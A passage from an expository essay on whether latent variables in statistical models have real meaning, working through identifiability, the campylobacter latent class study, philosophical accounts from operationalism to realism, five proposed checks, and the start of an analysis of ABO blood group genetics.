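# Whether the latent variables of statistical models carry human-understandable meaning

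## What a latent variable is and how it enters a model

A latent variable is a quantity in a statistical model that the data do not record. Researchers infer it from recorded quantities, called observables, indicators or manifest variables depending on the field. Geneticists inferred the genotypes behind the blood groups from how blood samples reacted. Psychologists infer intelligence from test scores, and computer scientists infer the "topics" of documents from word counts. In each case, researchers name the inferred quantity and then use that name in their reasoning. Statisticians have good methods for checking whether such a model fits the data, but it is much less clear what justifies the name.

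Writers disagree about what a latent variable is. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, collected several definitions. Some treat a latent variable as a construct of the researcher's imagination, some as a convenient summary of many measurements, and some as a thing that nobody could measure even in principle. Bollen objects to the last definition because nobody can know what will stay unmeasurable. Temperature, for example, was a latent variable until somebody built an accurate thermometer. He instead defines a variable as latent in a given sample if the sample has no values of it for at least some of the cases.

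This definition is broad enough to include the error term of an ordinary regression. That term combines omitted causes, measurement error and chance, and nobody would claim to understand the mixture as one thing, so a variable isn't meaningful just because it is latent.

### The general form

Write x for the observables of one case (a patient, say, or a document) and z for the latent variable. The modeller supplies two ingredients: p(z), which is how common each value of z is, and p(x | z), which is how probable each pattern of observables is among cases with that value of z. Since nobody sees z, the probability of the observables is a sum over all the values that z might have:

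p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x | z), summed over z

If z varies continuously, as temperature does, an integral replaces the sum:

p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x | z) dz

Both ingredients usually contain parameters. A parameter is a number that the analyst estimates from the data, such as the chance that an infected person runs a fever. It is the same for the whole population, whereas the latent variable differs from case to case. The standard way to estimate parameters, described in Chen's *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025), is to choose the values that make the recorded data most probable. This would be easy if z were recorded. Because it isn't, the analyst must first sum or integrate over z. The quantity to maximise then depends only on x and the parameters, so the fitting never compares z with anything in the world.

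To learn about z in a particular case, one runs the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x)

The result is the posterior, the probability of each value of z given what was observed. Blei (2014), in *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*, warns that fitting a model produces a posterior whatever the data. An analyst who fits a model of clusters will therefore obtain clusters, and finding them is not evidence that the model is good.

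Most latent variable models include one further assumption, conditional independence. Among cases with the same z, the observables are independent of each other:

p(x₁, x₂, … | z) = p(x₁ | z) p(x₂ | z) …

Once z is known, one observable doesn't help predict another. Any association between them in the whole population comes from mixing groups with different values of z. Many writers define latent variables by this property, which Bollen calls local independence. Bollen thinks this definition is a mistake. His counterexample is a questionnaire on morale and sense of belonging in which the answer to one question influences the answer to the next. Local independence fails there, but it would be odd to conclude that morale is no longer a latent variable.

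### A worked example

Suppose half of all patients belong to a hidden class z = 1 and the other half to z = 0. Fever and rash each occur with probability 0.9 in class 1 and 0.1 in class 0, and they are independent within each class.

Over the whole population each symptom then has probability 0.5, and if the two were independent there as well, they would occur together in 0.25 of patients. The model gives a different figure:

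p(both) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41

In this model, neither fever nor rash causes the other. The excess over 0.25 comes entirely from mixing two classes. The same arithmetic gives the other patterns, and Bayes' rule gives the last column.

| Symptoms | Contribution of z = 1 | Contribution of z = 0 | Total | Probability that z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.41 | 99% |
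| Fever only | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 50% |
| Rash only | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 50% |
| Neither | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.41 | 1% |

A patient with both symptoms almost certainly belongs to class 1, and it is tempting to say that such a patient is ill.

If the labels are exchanged, so that the symptoms have probability 0.9 in class 0 and 0.1 in class 1, the two middle columns swap and the totals stay the same. The fit depends only on the totals, so no number of patients could distinguish the two labellings. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) describe this "label swapping" as a general feature of models with hidden classes in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. With r classes, there are r! ways to number them, all with the same fit.

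The word "ill" therefore comes from someone who knew that the columns of data were symptoms, not from the mathematics. If the columns recorded correct answers to two exam questions instead of fever and rash, with every number unchanged, a natural name for the same hidden class would be "has done the reading".

### When the data settle the numbers

Relabelling is harmless because anyone can undo it, but other ambiguities are worse. A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters can never produce the same distribution of the observables, though in practice statisticians allow stated exceptions such as relabelling. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates a failure of identifiability with a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,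 and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so nobody could tell μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2, even with an endless record of tosses.

The model of fever and rash fails too, and relabelling does not explain the failure. Suppose the classes stay equal in size, but fever is certain in class 1 and impossible in class 0, and rash has probability 0.82 in class 1 and 0.18 in class 0. Both symptoms still occur together with probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.82 = 0.41, and the probabilities of the other three combinations are also unchanged. But the hidden class is now identical to fever. A patient with fever alone was equally likely to belong to either class in the original model, and certainly belongs to class 1 in this one. For any two yes-or-no observables, a model in which z copies one of them fits perfectly, whether or not there is any disease.

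A third symptom solves this problem. Allman and colleagues build on a theorem of Kruskal, who also pointed out that two observables never determine a model with two or more classes. With three yes-or-no observables, two classes are identifiable up to relabelling, apart from exceptional parameter values such as those that make the classes exactly alike. Suppose that cough is added, again with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. All three symptoms then occur together in 36.5% of patients, whereas a class that merely copied fever would yield 33.6%, and these can be told apart with a large enough sample. Having fewer parameters than freely varying proportions does not guarantee identifiability. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four yes-or-no observables, which has 14 parameters and 15 freely varying proportions, yet infinitely many parameter settings lead to the same distribution.

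Hyvärinen and colleagues write that when a model is not identifiable, "it seems futile to interpret the quantities estimated". It is hard to dispute that identifiability is necessary for interpretation, but it is not sufficient. Data on three symptoms determine the model's parameters, and identical data on three examination questions would determine the same parameter values, even though the latent variable would mean something different.

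### Specified and discovered variables

Analysts use their knowledge of the subject to name a specified latent variable and fix its definition and role before they fit the model. With a discovered latent variable, the fitting procedure determines the content, and people interpret and name it afterwards. Bollen makes the same distinction between a priori and a posteriori latent variables, but sees them as two points on a continuum, with most applications somewhere in between.

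Infection with campylobacter, a bacterium that causes gastroenteritis, is a good example of a specified variable. The usual test is to grow the bacteria from a stool sample, but some die on the way to the laboratory, so even this test, the best available, misses true cases. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, took the results of five tests on samples from 623 patients and modelled infection as a hidden class, z, with two values. They decided that z would represent infection before they fitted any model, and they used tests that manufacturers and laboratories had designed to detect it. Culture alone gave an infection rate of 9.0%. Their preferred model gave a rate of 10.5% and estimated that culture catches about 82% of infections. Using z to assess culture, which doctors would otherwise have treated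 as the truth, is reasonable only if one is confident that z is infection.

Chen notes that the latent variables in neural networks that generate images serve to make the model flexible enough to produce realistic pictures. Engineers freely change the architecture if the pictures improve, and the interpretation of any single latent dimension is secondary. Chen contrasts this with factor analysis, a classical method in which the latent variables (factors) are supposed to represent constructs based on knowledge of the subject.

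The contrast is a little too neat, because factor analysis comes in two versions. In its simplest form each observable is a multiple of the factor plus noise:

xⱼ = λⱼ z + noise

The multiplier λⱼ is the loading of the observable on the factor. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, people who are one unit higher on the factor score on average 0.8 units higher on the test. Bollen explains that in confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the number of factors, their meaning and the pattern of loadings before looking at the data. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher extracts factors from the data without specifying these in advance. With several factors, the researcher can also rotate them, that is, change the axes, without changing the fit. The equations can look the same in both kinds of analysis, so a reader who saw only the fitted model might be unable to tell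 whether the researcher decided what the factors meant before or after fitting it.

In much applied work, theory or custom fixes the equations, researchers estimate the parameters from data, and then they name the result. In *Symptom patterns and health service use of women in early adulthood*, an Australian study, researchers assumed that hidden classes lay behind women's reported symptoms but had no prior hypothesis about how many classes there were or which symptoms belonged to each. They fitted models with one to six classes and chose among them partly by statistical criteria and partly by "substantive meaningfulness". This is common practice. In *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025) examined 313 analyses of this type. They call the choice of the number of classes critical but subjective, and say there is no one true model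 to find. Researchers select such classes partly because the classes make sense to them, so one should be careful about treating this as evidence for the classes.

A later case is less exposed to that worry. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) fitted three latent variables to answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, without giving the method the survey's own grouping of questions into topics. The researchers named each variable by looking at which answers it shifted. Two of the variables lined up with the axes of Inglehart and Welzel's well-known map of cultures, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. This gives the names some outside support, but the support is weaker because Inglehart and Welzel drew on the same series of surveys.

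### Models that are wrong

All of this assumes that the model could be true. A model is mis-specified if no setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of the data. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt gives the example of a straight line fitted to points that lie on a quadratic curve. The best line depends on which stretch of the curve the points came from, and adding more points from the same stretch does not change that. According to *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, a page of research notes, there are very few situations in which anyone should think a model is well-specified.

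In the campylobacter study, a latent variable model that assumed conditional independence predicted about 34 patients with positive results on all five tests, but there were 41. Every measure of fit rejected the model. The likely reason is that three of the tests rely on immune reactions and can make the same mistake on the same sample. When Asselineau and colleagues allowed for extra dependence among those three, the overall tests of fit no longer rejected the model, though only narrowly. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, conditional independence may often fail in diagnostic work, and ignoring the failure can bias estimates of how accurate the tests are and how common the condition is.

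### Fit and understanding

A model can fit well even if its latent variable has little meaning, and it can fit badly even if the intended meaning is clear. The model whose hidden class copied fever fitted its data perfectly, but the class meant nothing beyond fever. The rejected campylobacter model fitted badly, although everyone involved knew what its latent variable was supposed to be. Sorgente and colleagues point out that a model that fits well may also be uninformative about individuals. In the example of fever and rash, 18% of patients have exactly one symptom, and for them the true model can do no better than a coin toss. Naming a variable does not solve these problems. As Steinhardt remarks of economic models, calling a variable "the utility function" does not make it one.

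Suppose a doctor and a clerk use the same fitted model of symptoms and agree exactly on p(x). The doctor takes z to be a bacterial infection and draws conclusions that aren't in the equations, for instance that the patient may pass it on and that an antibiotic may help. The clerk can't draw these conclusions because he knows z only as the number that makes the columns of the table independent. The question is what must be true beyond p(x) for the doctor to be right, that is, for z to be something a person can name, recognise outside the data that produced it, and reason from without being misled.

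## What would give such a variable meaning

Psychologists have argued about what could make an interpretation of a latent variable correct, because they have no laboratory test for a trait such as anxiety. Borsboom describes three of their answers in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. A word like "anxiety" might mean the procedure that produces a test score, get its meaning from its links to the other terms of a theory, or refer to something that exists and affects what people do. A fourth answer, familiar from discussions of machine learning, is that a latent variable is a useful summary that causes nothing.

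### Shorthand for observations

The simplest view is that a latent variable means nothing beyond the observations used to compute it. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave this view its classic form in 1927, when he equated a concept's meaning with the operations used to measure it. Operationalists, who hold this view, might define a laboratory rat's hunger as the number of hours since its last meal, which avoids the question of whether hunger is real.

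MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) thought that some scientific terms work this way, that others don't, and that their fellow psychologists were confusing the two. They called the first kind "intervening variables". Resistance is an example, because stating a wire's resistance means stating how many amperes will flow for a given number of volts, and there is nothing more to know about it. They called the second kind "hypothetical constructs". Electron is an example, because an electron is supposed to be an entity, and no list of observations captures everything physicists mean by the word.

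They offered a logical test for telling intervening variables from hypothetical constructs. Statements about an intervening variable are true if and only if certain empirical laws are true. Statements about a hypothetical construct also require the laws to be true, but they can be false even when the laws hold. For example, a physicist can derive the law that pressure times volume is constant from the hypothesis that a gas consists of small elastic particles. But the law doesn't imply that the particles exist, so it could hold even if there were none.

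Their main example was "habit strength", a quantity in Clark Hull's theory of learning. Hull wrote it as

H = M (1 − e^(−kw)) e^(−jt) e^(−ut′) (1 − e^(−iN))

where w is the amount of reward, t the delay before it comes, t′ the interval between stimulus and response, N the number of rewarded trials, and the remaining letters are constants. An experimenter can record all four of these variables. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that the grouping is arbitrary. One could give a name to the last bracket alone, or multiply three of the factors together and name the product, and there are 15 such sets of intervening variables, all equivalent. To ask whether H exists is therefore only to ask whether the equation fits. If Hull means some state of the nervous system, he has added what they call "surplus meaning", a phrase they take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, and then he could be wrong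 even if the equation is right.

The doctor's z has a good deal of surplus meaning, since neither contagion nor antibiotics appear in the table of symptoms. An operationalist would advise the doctor to give up that surplus meaning. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that people would then also have to give up much of what they ordinarily do with latent variable models. If operations define a concept, different operations define different concepts. In a test with three questions, a, b and c, the variable behind a and b would be different from the variable behind b and c, so nobody could even formulate the claim that the whole test measures a single variable. But testers rely on that claim whenever they give different people different questions and place everyone on one scale. Similarly, in the example of fever and rash, cough was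 added to help determine the hidden class behind the first two symptoms, but a strict operationalist would have to say that adding it replaced that class with a new one.

An operationalist can reply by merging variables that behave alike. If a new test predicts the scores on an old one, then everything people know about the old test applies to the new one too. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered a proposal of this kind and answered that the inference is safe only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither has any reliable variation of its own. Fever and rash in the example correlate at 0.64, which is strong by the standards of psychology but far too weak to treat them as interchangeable. Operationalism is still a fair description of resistance, and of any score that people use only as a score, but it can't account for the doctor's inferences.

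### A place in a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl wrote about tests for which nobody has a satisfactory criterion. A tester can check a spelling test against dictation, but it is hard to say what a test of "latent hostility" could be checked against. They define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that their test performance is assumed to reflect. Its meaning comes from statements that people with this attribute will probably act in manner Y in situation X. A set of such statements, linking the construct to observations and to other constructs, is a nomological network, which Trochim translates as "lawful network" in *The Nomological Network*. Of the four accounts, this comes closest to the everyday idea that something makes sense when it fits with what one already knows.

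Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the procedure with an invented test. Suppose that scores on it correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology examination. This correlation needs interpretation only once a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because it might instead measure academic ambition. The psychologist collects more results. Scores correlate at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, at 0.55 with how much their thinking is disrupted by painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety states have the highest average score, followed by people with reactive depression, people with no diagnosis and psychopathic personalities. Scores have almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which is evidence against the ambition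 interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl would now accept the anxiety interpretation, provided that the current theory of anxiety accommodates the correlations that were found and does not predict any that were not.

A network can also correct the observations it began with. People first got the idea of temperature from touch, and a column of mercury was at first of interest only because it tended to rise when things felt hot. Mercury gave better agreement between observers and more regular laws. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. By then nobody would have rejected a thermometer because its reading differed from how hot something felt. Cronbach and Meehl call this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, and consider it legitimate. It would explain how a doctor can use z to find fault with a laboratory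 test that was once the standard for z.

The weakness of the account is that few networks outside physics are as tight as that one. Borsboom says psychologists have "nomological sketchwork", loose connections between loosely defined notions that fit too many interpretations to settle what any term means. He mentions a study in which theorists who had to define intelligence each gave a slightly different answer. Cronbach and Meehl themselves admit that when two tests of the same construct fail to correlate as expected, there is no way to tell whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the construct.

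Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that this complaint applies to psychologists rather than to networks. He says that few researchers have followed the recommendation to quantify how well a measure fits its network, that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown, and that researchers should start quantifying this fit. This seems right, but a better network would not remove every difficulty. Eighteenth-century chemists had a detailed theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. They could explain what it was, use it to connect burning with rusting, and largely agree about it, but it did not exist. A place in a network can make a term understandable without guaranteeing that the term refers to anything real.

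### A name for a real cause

A realist about latent variables thinks the variable stands for something that exists and causes the observations. Borsboom and colleagues argue that using these models in the usual way commits people to realism, whatever they say about their philosophy.

They begin by separating two things that are both called latent variables. One is a symbol in a set of equations. The other is a score, usually a weighted total, which the analyst computes for each person and which isn't latent. Analysts call the score an estimate, but it can't be an estimate of the symbol, because nobody gives an intelligence test to learn about a symbol. So analysts must think the score estimates something in the world.

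A model can fit the data well even if its latent variable stands for nothing real. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration by Wood, who had people toss coins and treated heads and tails as right and wrong answers. The results agreed perfectly with the Rasch model, a standard model of test-taking in which the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. They also cite a theorem of Suppes and Zanotti, which implies that some latent variable will account for any three yes-or-no observables that have a joint distribution, as one group's answers to three yes-or-no questions do.

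Nor does fit reveal what form the variable takes. The example of fever and rash shows why. Suppose a proportion π of patients belongs to class 1, and let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the classes in the probability of each symptom. The covariance of the symptoms, a measure of how far they vary together, is

π(1 − π) d₁ d₂ = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16

If illness is instead a matter of degree, represented by a continuous factor with variance 1 and a loading of 0.4 on each symptom, the covariance is again 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Borsboom and colleagues report Bartholomew's general result that a model with k classes yields the same means, variances and covariances as a model with k − 1 continuous factors. Someone working only from covariances could therefore replace five dimensions of personality with six types of person.

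If the data don't determine which model to use, psychologists must choose on other grounds. They nearly always choose a "reflective" model, in which the observables depend on the latent variable, over a "formative" one, in which the latent variable depends on the observables. A formative model naturally suits socioeconomic status, since a rise in salary raises a person's status and not the other way round. For dominance, psychologists choose a reflective model because they think that being dominant causes a person to agree with "I would make a good military leader". In choosing for this reason, they already assume that dominance exists before the answers.

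Suppose that John scores higher than Jane and an analyst concludes that he is more intelligent. The theory of these models includes formulas for the probability that this conclusion is wrong, but it can be wrong only if there is a true order. Borsboom and colleagues think that Bayesian statistics doesn't avoid the need for a true value, because an analyst who spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible values of a parameter is certain that it has one of them. Saying that all models are false doesn't avoid it either, since a false model is one that fails to match something.

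Borsboom and colleagues argue that statisticians who call a model "true" mean more than that it fits the whole population perfectly. They give the example of two models that always fit equally well, one with a single latent variable and the other with two correlated ones. If "true" meant only "fits", assuming that one model is true would be the same as assuming that the other is. An analyst could then estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming there is only one. They concede that they have shown only that realism is the natural interpretation of the practice, not that it is the only possible one.

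I think this concession should be larger.

The argument shows what users of these models assume, but the assumption may be false. An analyst who fitted the Rasch model to coin tosses would talk of estimating the tossers' ability, with the usual margins of error, even though no such ability exists. Error may also be possible without a hidden quantity. John's score on forty questions could differ from the score he would get on an endless supply of questions of the same kind, and an analyst could be wrong about that second score even if nothing hidden lay behind it. A realist will ask what makes the unseen questions "of the same kind", and it is hard to answer without saying that they measure the same thing.

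### Differences between people and causes within them

Borsboom and colleagues say that even if realism is correct, the usual models don't support claims about individuals. If people at John's level of intelligence have a 0.7 probability of answering a question correctly, John himself might have a 0.7 chance each time he sees it, or 70% of the people at his level might always answer correctly and the other 30% never do. The model is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require testing John repeatedly and wiping his memory between tests.

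So "Einstein did well because he was intelligent" may mean that if the tester had drawn a less intelligent person from the population, the score would have been lower. The model supports that claim. If the sentence means that intelligence did something inside Einstein, the model provides no evidence either way. Borsboom and colleagues imagine him continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence does not appear in this account. Height is different because it can be varied within one person, for example by giving Einstein platform shoes so that he can reach the same shelf as a taller man.

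Borsboom and colleagues describe a simulation by Molenaar and colleagues in which people had different structures. One person's responses varied over time along one dimension, another's along two, and so on. A model of the differences between people at a single moment still fitted excellently with only one or two factors, even when most of the individuals had some other structure. Whether a variable applies within people therefore has to be investigated separately. Arousal may vary from hour to hour in one person along the same dimension on which people differ from each other, which would make it "locally homogeneous". Distress might have one dimension in some people and several in others, which would make it "locally heterogeneous". A perfectly stable trait would be "locally irrelevant", because it would explain differences between people but no change in anyone. Borsboom and colleagues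 find it embarrassing that psychologists can't say with confidence which of these categories intelligence and the main personality traits belong to. In *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, Hood (2008) similarly argues that psychologists have to treat abilities as real to do their work, but that the general factor of intelligence makes sense only as a relation between individuals.

The philosopher Weinberger objected in 2015 that this position is unstable. According to *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015), his argument uses Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which do(z = 0) means setting z to 0 by intervention rather than observing that it is 0. In that theory, a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one part of it. Weinberger inferred that it must be a cause for at least one person. If intelligence causes differences in test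 scores, there must be at least one person whose score would change if their intelligence were changed.

Borsboom's reply turns on what a score on the factor is. Psychologists usually scale the factor to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that "John's score is 1" means only that 84% of people are below him. There are then two ways to bring about do(z = 0) for John. One can lower John, or one can leave him alone and raise everybody else until the population mean μ is 1 while the standard deviation σ stays at 1, which gives him a new score of

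(1 − μ)/σ = (1 − 1)/1 = 0

Nothing has happened to John, yet his test score falls relative to other people's, as the model predicts. Borsboom compares this with the Tour de France. Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in 2014 because he finished first, and he would have lost it if he had ridden more slowly or someone else had ridden faster. Smoking is different, because whether John smokes would still be a fact about him if he were the last person alive.

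The reply shows that a cause of differences between people need not be a cause inside any of them, but Borsboom calls the resulting interpretation unsatisfying. He notes that a search for "genes for intelligence" or a study of what antidepressants do to depression hardly makes sense on it. The doctor's case avoids this problem because infection, like smoking, is present or absent in a patient regardless of other patients, and an antibiotic acts on the patient rather than on the patient's rank. Two latent variables with identical equations can therefore differ in whether they support any statement about an individual.

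### A summary that causes nothing

*Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity* traces the suspicion that theoretical terms are convenient fictions back to the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger. For some latent variables, this is hardly controversial. Socioeconomic status summarises income, education and neighbourhood, and few people think it produces them. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) extends the idea to general intelligence, on the hypothesis that separate abilities help each other develop and so come to correlate without a common cause. If so, the general factor is an index, and choosing between indices is a practical matter that depends mainly on how well each predicts. This answers an objection from Borsboom and colleagues that people who treat latent variables as mere summaries can give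 no principled reason for weighting a total one way rather than another.

A more sweeping claim is that latent variables never cause observations in any model. One argument for it is that the formula for p(x) contains nothing about causes. A variational autoencoder, a neural network with latent variables, can fit a set of images very closely without z meaning anything, and in some image generators z is pure noise. A second argument, from physics, is that events happen to particles, and people calculate quantities such as a stone's centre of mass from those particles. There need be nothing special at that point in the stone. A summary also belongs to the same moment as whatever it summarises, whereas a cause has to come before its effect. On this view, an earlier summary may help to predict a later one, and people may loosely call it a cause of the later one, but it doesn't cause the data.

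A simple example suggests otherwise. Let z be the position, orientation and velocity of a moving object, and let x be the pixels in one frame from a video camera. It seems natural to say that z causes x. z also contains information that x lacks, so it can't be just a summary of x. If no force acts on the object, its present position and velocity determine where it will be in the next frame, but the present pixels don't, because a ball moving left and a ball moving right can produce the same still picture.

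Light takes time to reach the camera, and position and velocity do not determine the colours in the picture, so z is at most one aspect of what caused the picture. Someone who holds the summary view can point this out, but it does not seem enough to defend the general claim. By the same standard an infection would not cause a fever, since "infection" also leaves out nearly everything about the particles involved. The dispute is easier to settle once we ask what z is supposed to summarise. A summary of the recorded data, such as a weighted total, adds nothing to the data and did not produce them. If z instead summarises the state of the world from which the data came, it can contain facts that the data omit, and changing that state can change the data. The first argument survives in a weaker form, because the formula is the same in both cases and so cannot show which kind of summary z is.

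### Models that people build without a theory

With a specified variable, the place to look is the theory that went into the model. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, give the example of a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population of N people into S who can catch a disease, I who have it and can pass it on, and R who have recovered or died:

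dS/dt = −β S I / N

dI/dt = β S I / N − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

Here β is the rate of infection and γ the rate at which people recover or die. No term moves people from I back to S, because modellers assume, based on immunology, that people who recover are immune. Modellers give the letters their meanings before seeing any data, and use the data mainly to estimate β and γ.

Philosophers disagree about whether machine learning involves anything comparable. According to Termine and colleagues, Napoletani and co-authors think that prior understanding of the phenomenon plays no role in building such models, while Hansen and Quinon think that expert knowledge enters at every stage. Pietsch takes a middle position, arguing that people need theory to decide which quantities to record, but that the method assumes nothing about how those quantities depend on each other.

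Termine and colleagues think the answer depends on the stage of the work. They call training "theory-indifferent" because people can do it without consulting the theory of the field, though they often do consult it. An engineer can minimise the same measure of error whether the model predicts cancer from age or income from financial risk. But the data can bring theory into the model, which they call "theory-infection". For example, biologists who maintain databases sort the entries under biological terms, so a model trained on them absorbs some biology that nobody deliberately put there. Scientists who want to use the model for more than prediction also need theory to interpret it, because its components don't straightforwardly match their concepts, a mismatch that Termine and colleagues call a "structural semantic gap".

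Termine and colleagues illustrate closing the gap with a 2011 study by Capriotti and Altman, who trained a classifier on 51 input values to separate mutations that cause cancer from harmless ones. The study also related the mutations to the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of biological processes. Terms such as "growth" and "kinase activity" scored high for the cancer-causing mutations, as a biologist would expect. This tells biologists, in their own vocabulary, roughly what the model has learned, but Termine and colleagues caution that it does not show the model is reliable. The case is also easy because people chose the categories "cancer-causing" and "neutral" before training began, whereas a discovered variable has no such starting point. Theory-infection adds a further difficulty, because if the data already carry the experts' categories, it is less impressive when the experts recognise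 those categories in the result.

### Five checks

These accounts disagree about what meaning is, but each one suggests something that a person can look for in a particular case.

1. What fixes the variable's reference? Operationalists point to a procedure and realists to a thing in the world, and both require something more than the name. It might be a definition, a known mechanism, or a set of tests that people designed to detect the thing. If the only link is that somebody looked at the output and thought of a word, the variable does badly here.

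2. Do the data determine it? The equivalent models of Borsboom and colleagues make this more than a question about parameters. One should ask whether the data settle how many variables there are and whether they are matters of kind or of degree, and which assumptions do the settling.

3. Does it recur with other samples and indicators? Operationalism failed over the claim that different questions can measure one thing. If that claim is true of a variable, a researcher who starts with different questions and different people should find the variable again.

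4. Do informed people agree on what it is? This comes from the network account, and agreement on a label is not enough. People who understand a variable should also agree on what follows from it, including which correlations ought to be absent. Their agreement counts for more if they reach it separately and if nobody has built their categories into the data.

5. Does it hold up under intervention or independent measurement? The thermometer, the platform shoes and the moving object all involve some way of getting at the variable other than through the original data. One should also ask whether the evidence concerns individuals or only the differences between them.

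Infection with campylobacter does well on most of these checks. The tests were designed to detect it, which makes clear what the variable refers to, and doctors broadly agree about what infection is and what follows from it. Growing the bacterium shows its presence directly, but culture was also one of the model's indicators, so it was not an independent check. Infection does worst on the second check, because the estimates relied on an assumption about which tests make the same mistakes.

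A variable can pass some of these checks and fail others. Phlogiston would have passed the fourth for many years but could never have passed the fifth. A factor might turn up in every sample and still have no agreed interpretation. How much a failure matters also depends on what people claim for the variable. Socioeconomic status can be changed only by changing income, education or neighbourhood, but that is not a flaw, because people only need it to summarise them. If an infection could be changed only by changing its symptoms, the doctor would have been treating a list of symptoms rather than their cause.

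## The hidden genotype behind the ABO blood groups

Geneticists defined the genotype behind the ABO blood groups, a latent variable, before fitting any models. They argued about it for years on indirect evidence and eventually read it from DNA. Doctors who model campylobacter infection, by contrast, have no fully reliable way to check which patients are infected.

*Karl Landsteiner (1868–1943)*, a biographical review, describes how Landsteiner mixed blood samples from different people in 1900 and noticed that some mixtures clumped, in a predictable pattern. The pattern depends on two substances, A and B, that red blood cells may carry on their surface. A technician tests for them with two serums, one that clumps cells carrying A and one that clumps cells carrying B. Blood is type A if its cells clump only with the first serum, type B if only with the second, type AB if with both, and type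 O if with neither. The observables are two yes-or-no results per person, as in the fever and rash example. The latent variable is the person's genotype, meaning the versions of the relevant gene or genes that the person inherited.

### Two theories of the genotype

In Mendelian genetics, a person has two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and passes one at random to each child. A variant is dominant if a single copy is enough to produce its effect. Emil von Dungern and Ludwik Hirszfeld found in 1910 that A and B are both dominant, and they proposed that two separate genes were responsible, one with the variants A and a and the other with B and b. In their model, a person with at least one A has the A substance, a person with at least one B has the B substance, and a person with neither (aabb) is type O.

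The mathematician Felix Bernstein proposed in 1924 that a single gene with three variants, A, B and O, determines the ABO blood groups. A and B each produce their own substance, and O produces neither. According to Garrison, Morton and Norman's bibliography of medical history, he worked this out by statistical analysis.

The two-gene theory allows nine genotypes, four of which (AABB, AABb, AaBB and AaBb) test as type AB. The one-gene theory allows six: AA and AO for type A, BB and BO for type B, AB for type AB, and OO for type O. Under either theory, the blood test gives the same result for a type A person with two A variants as for one with a single A variant.

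### The frequencies that each theory predicts

Let p, q and r be the proportions of A, B and O among all copies of Bernstein's gene in a population, so that p + q + r = 1. If people mate at random with respect to this gene, a child's two copies are like two independent draws from the whole pool. The probabilities of the possible pairs come from multiplying out the square:

(p + q + r)² = p² + q² + r² + 2pq + 2pr + 2qr

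The factor of 2 appears because a child can inherit A from the mother and O from the father, or the reverse. Grouping the pairs by blood type gives

O = r²

A = p² + 2pr

B = q² + 2qr

AB = 2pq

Suppose p = 0.27, q = 0.08 and r = 0.65. Then 42.4% of people are type A and 4.3% are type AB, so 46.7% carry the A substance. By the same calculation, 15.4% carry the B substance. The two-gene theory can match both totals with suitable frequencies for the two genes. But if the genes are independent, the proportion of people with both substances must be the product of the totals, 0.467 × 0.154, or about 7.2%.

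| Blood type | One gene | Two genes |
|---|---|---|
| O | 42.3% | 45.1% |
| A | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| B | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| AB | 4.3% | 7.2% |

In a sample of 1,000 people, the one-gene theory predicts about 43 with type AB blood, and the two-gene theory predicts about 72. Chance would typically move either number by six to eight, so a sample of that size can usually distinguish between the theories.

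Bernstein's theory also places a condition on the four proportions that an investigator can check directly. People of types O and B are those with no A variant, so together they make up (q + r)² = (1 − p)² of the population. People of types O and A likewise make up (1 − q)². An investigator can therefore calculate p, q and r separately:

p = 1 − √(O + B)

q = 1 − √(O + A)

r = √O

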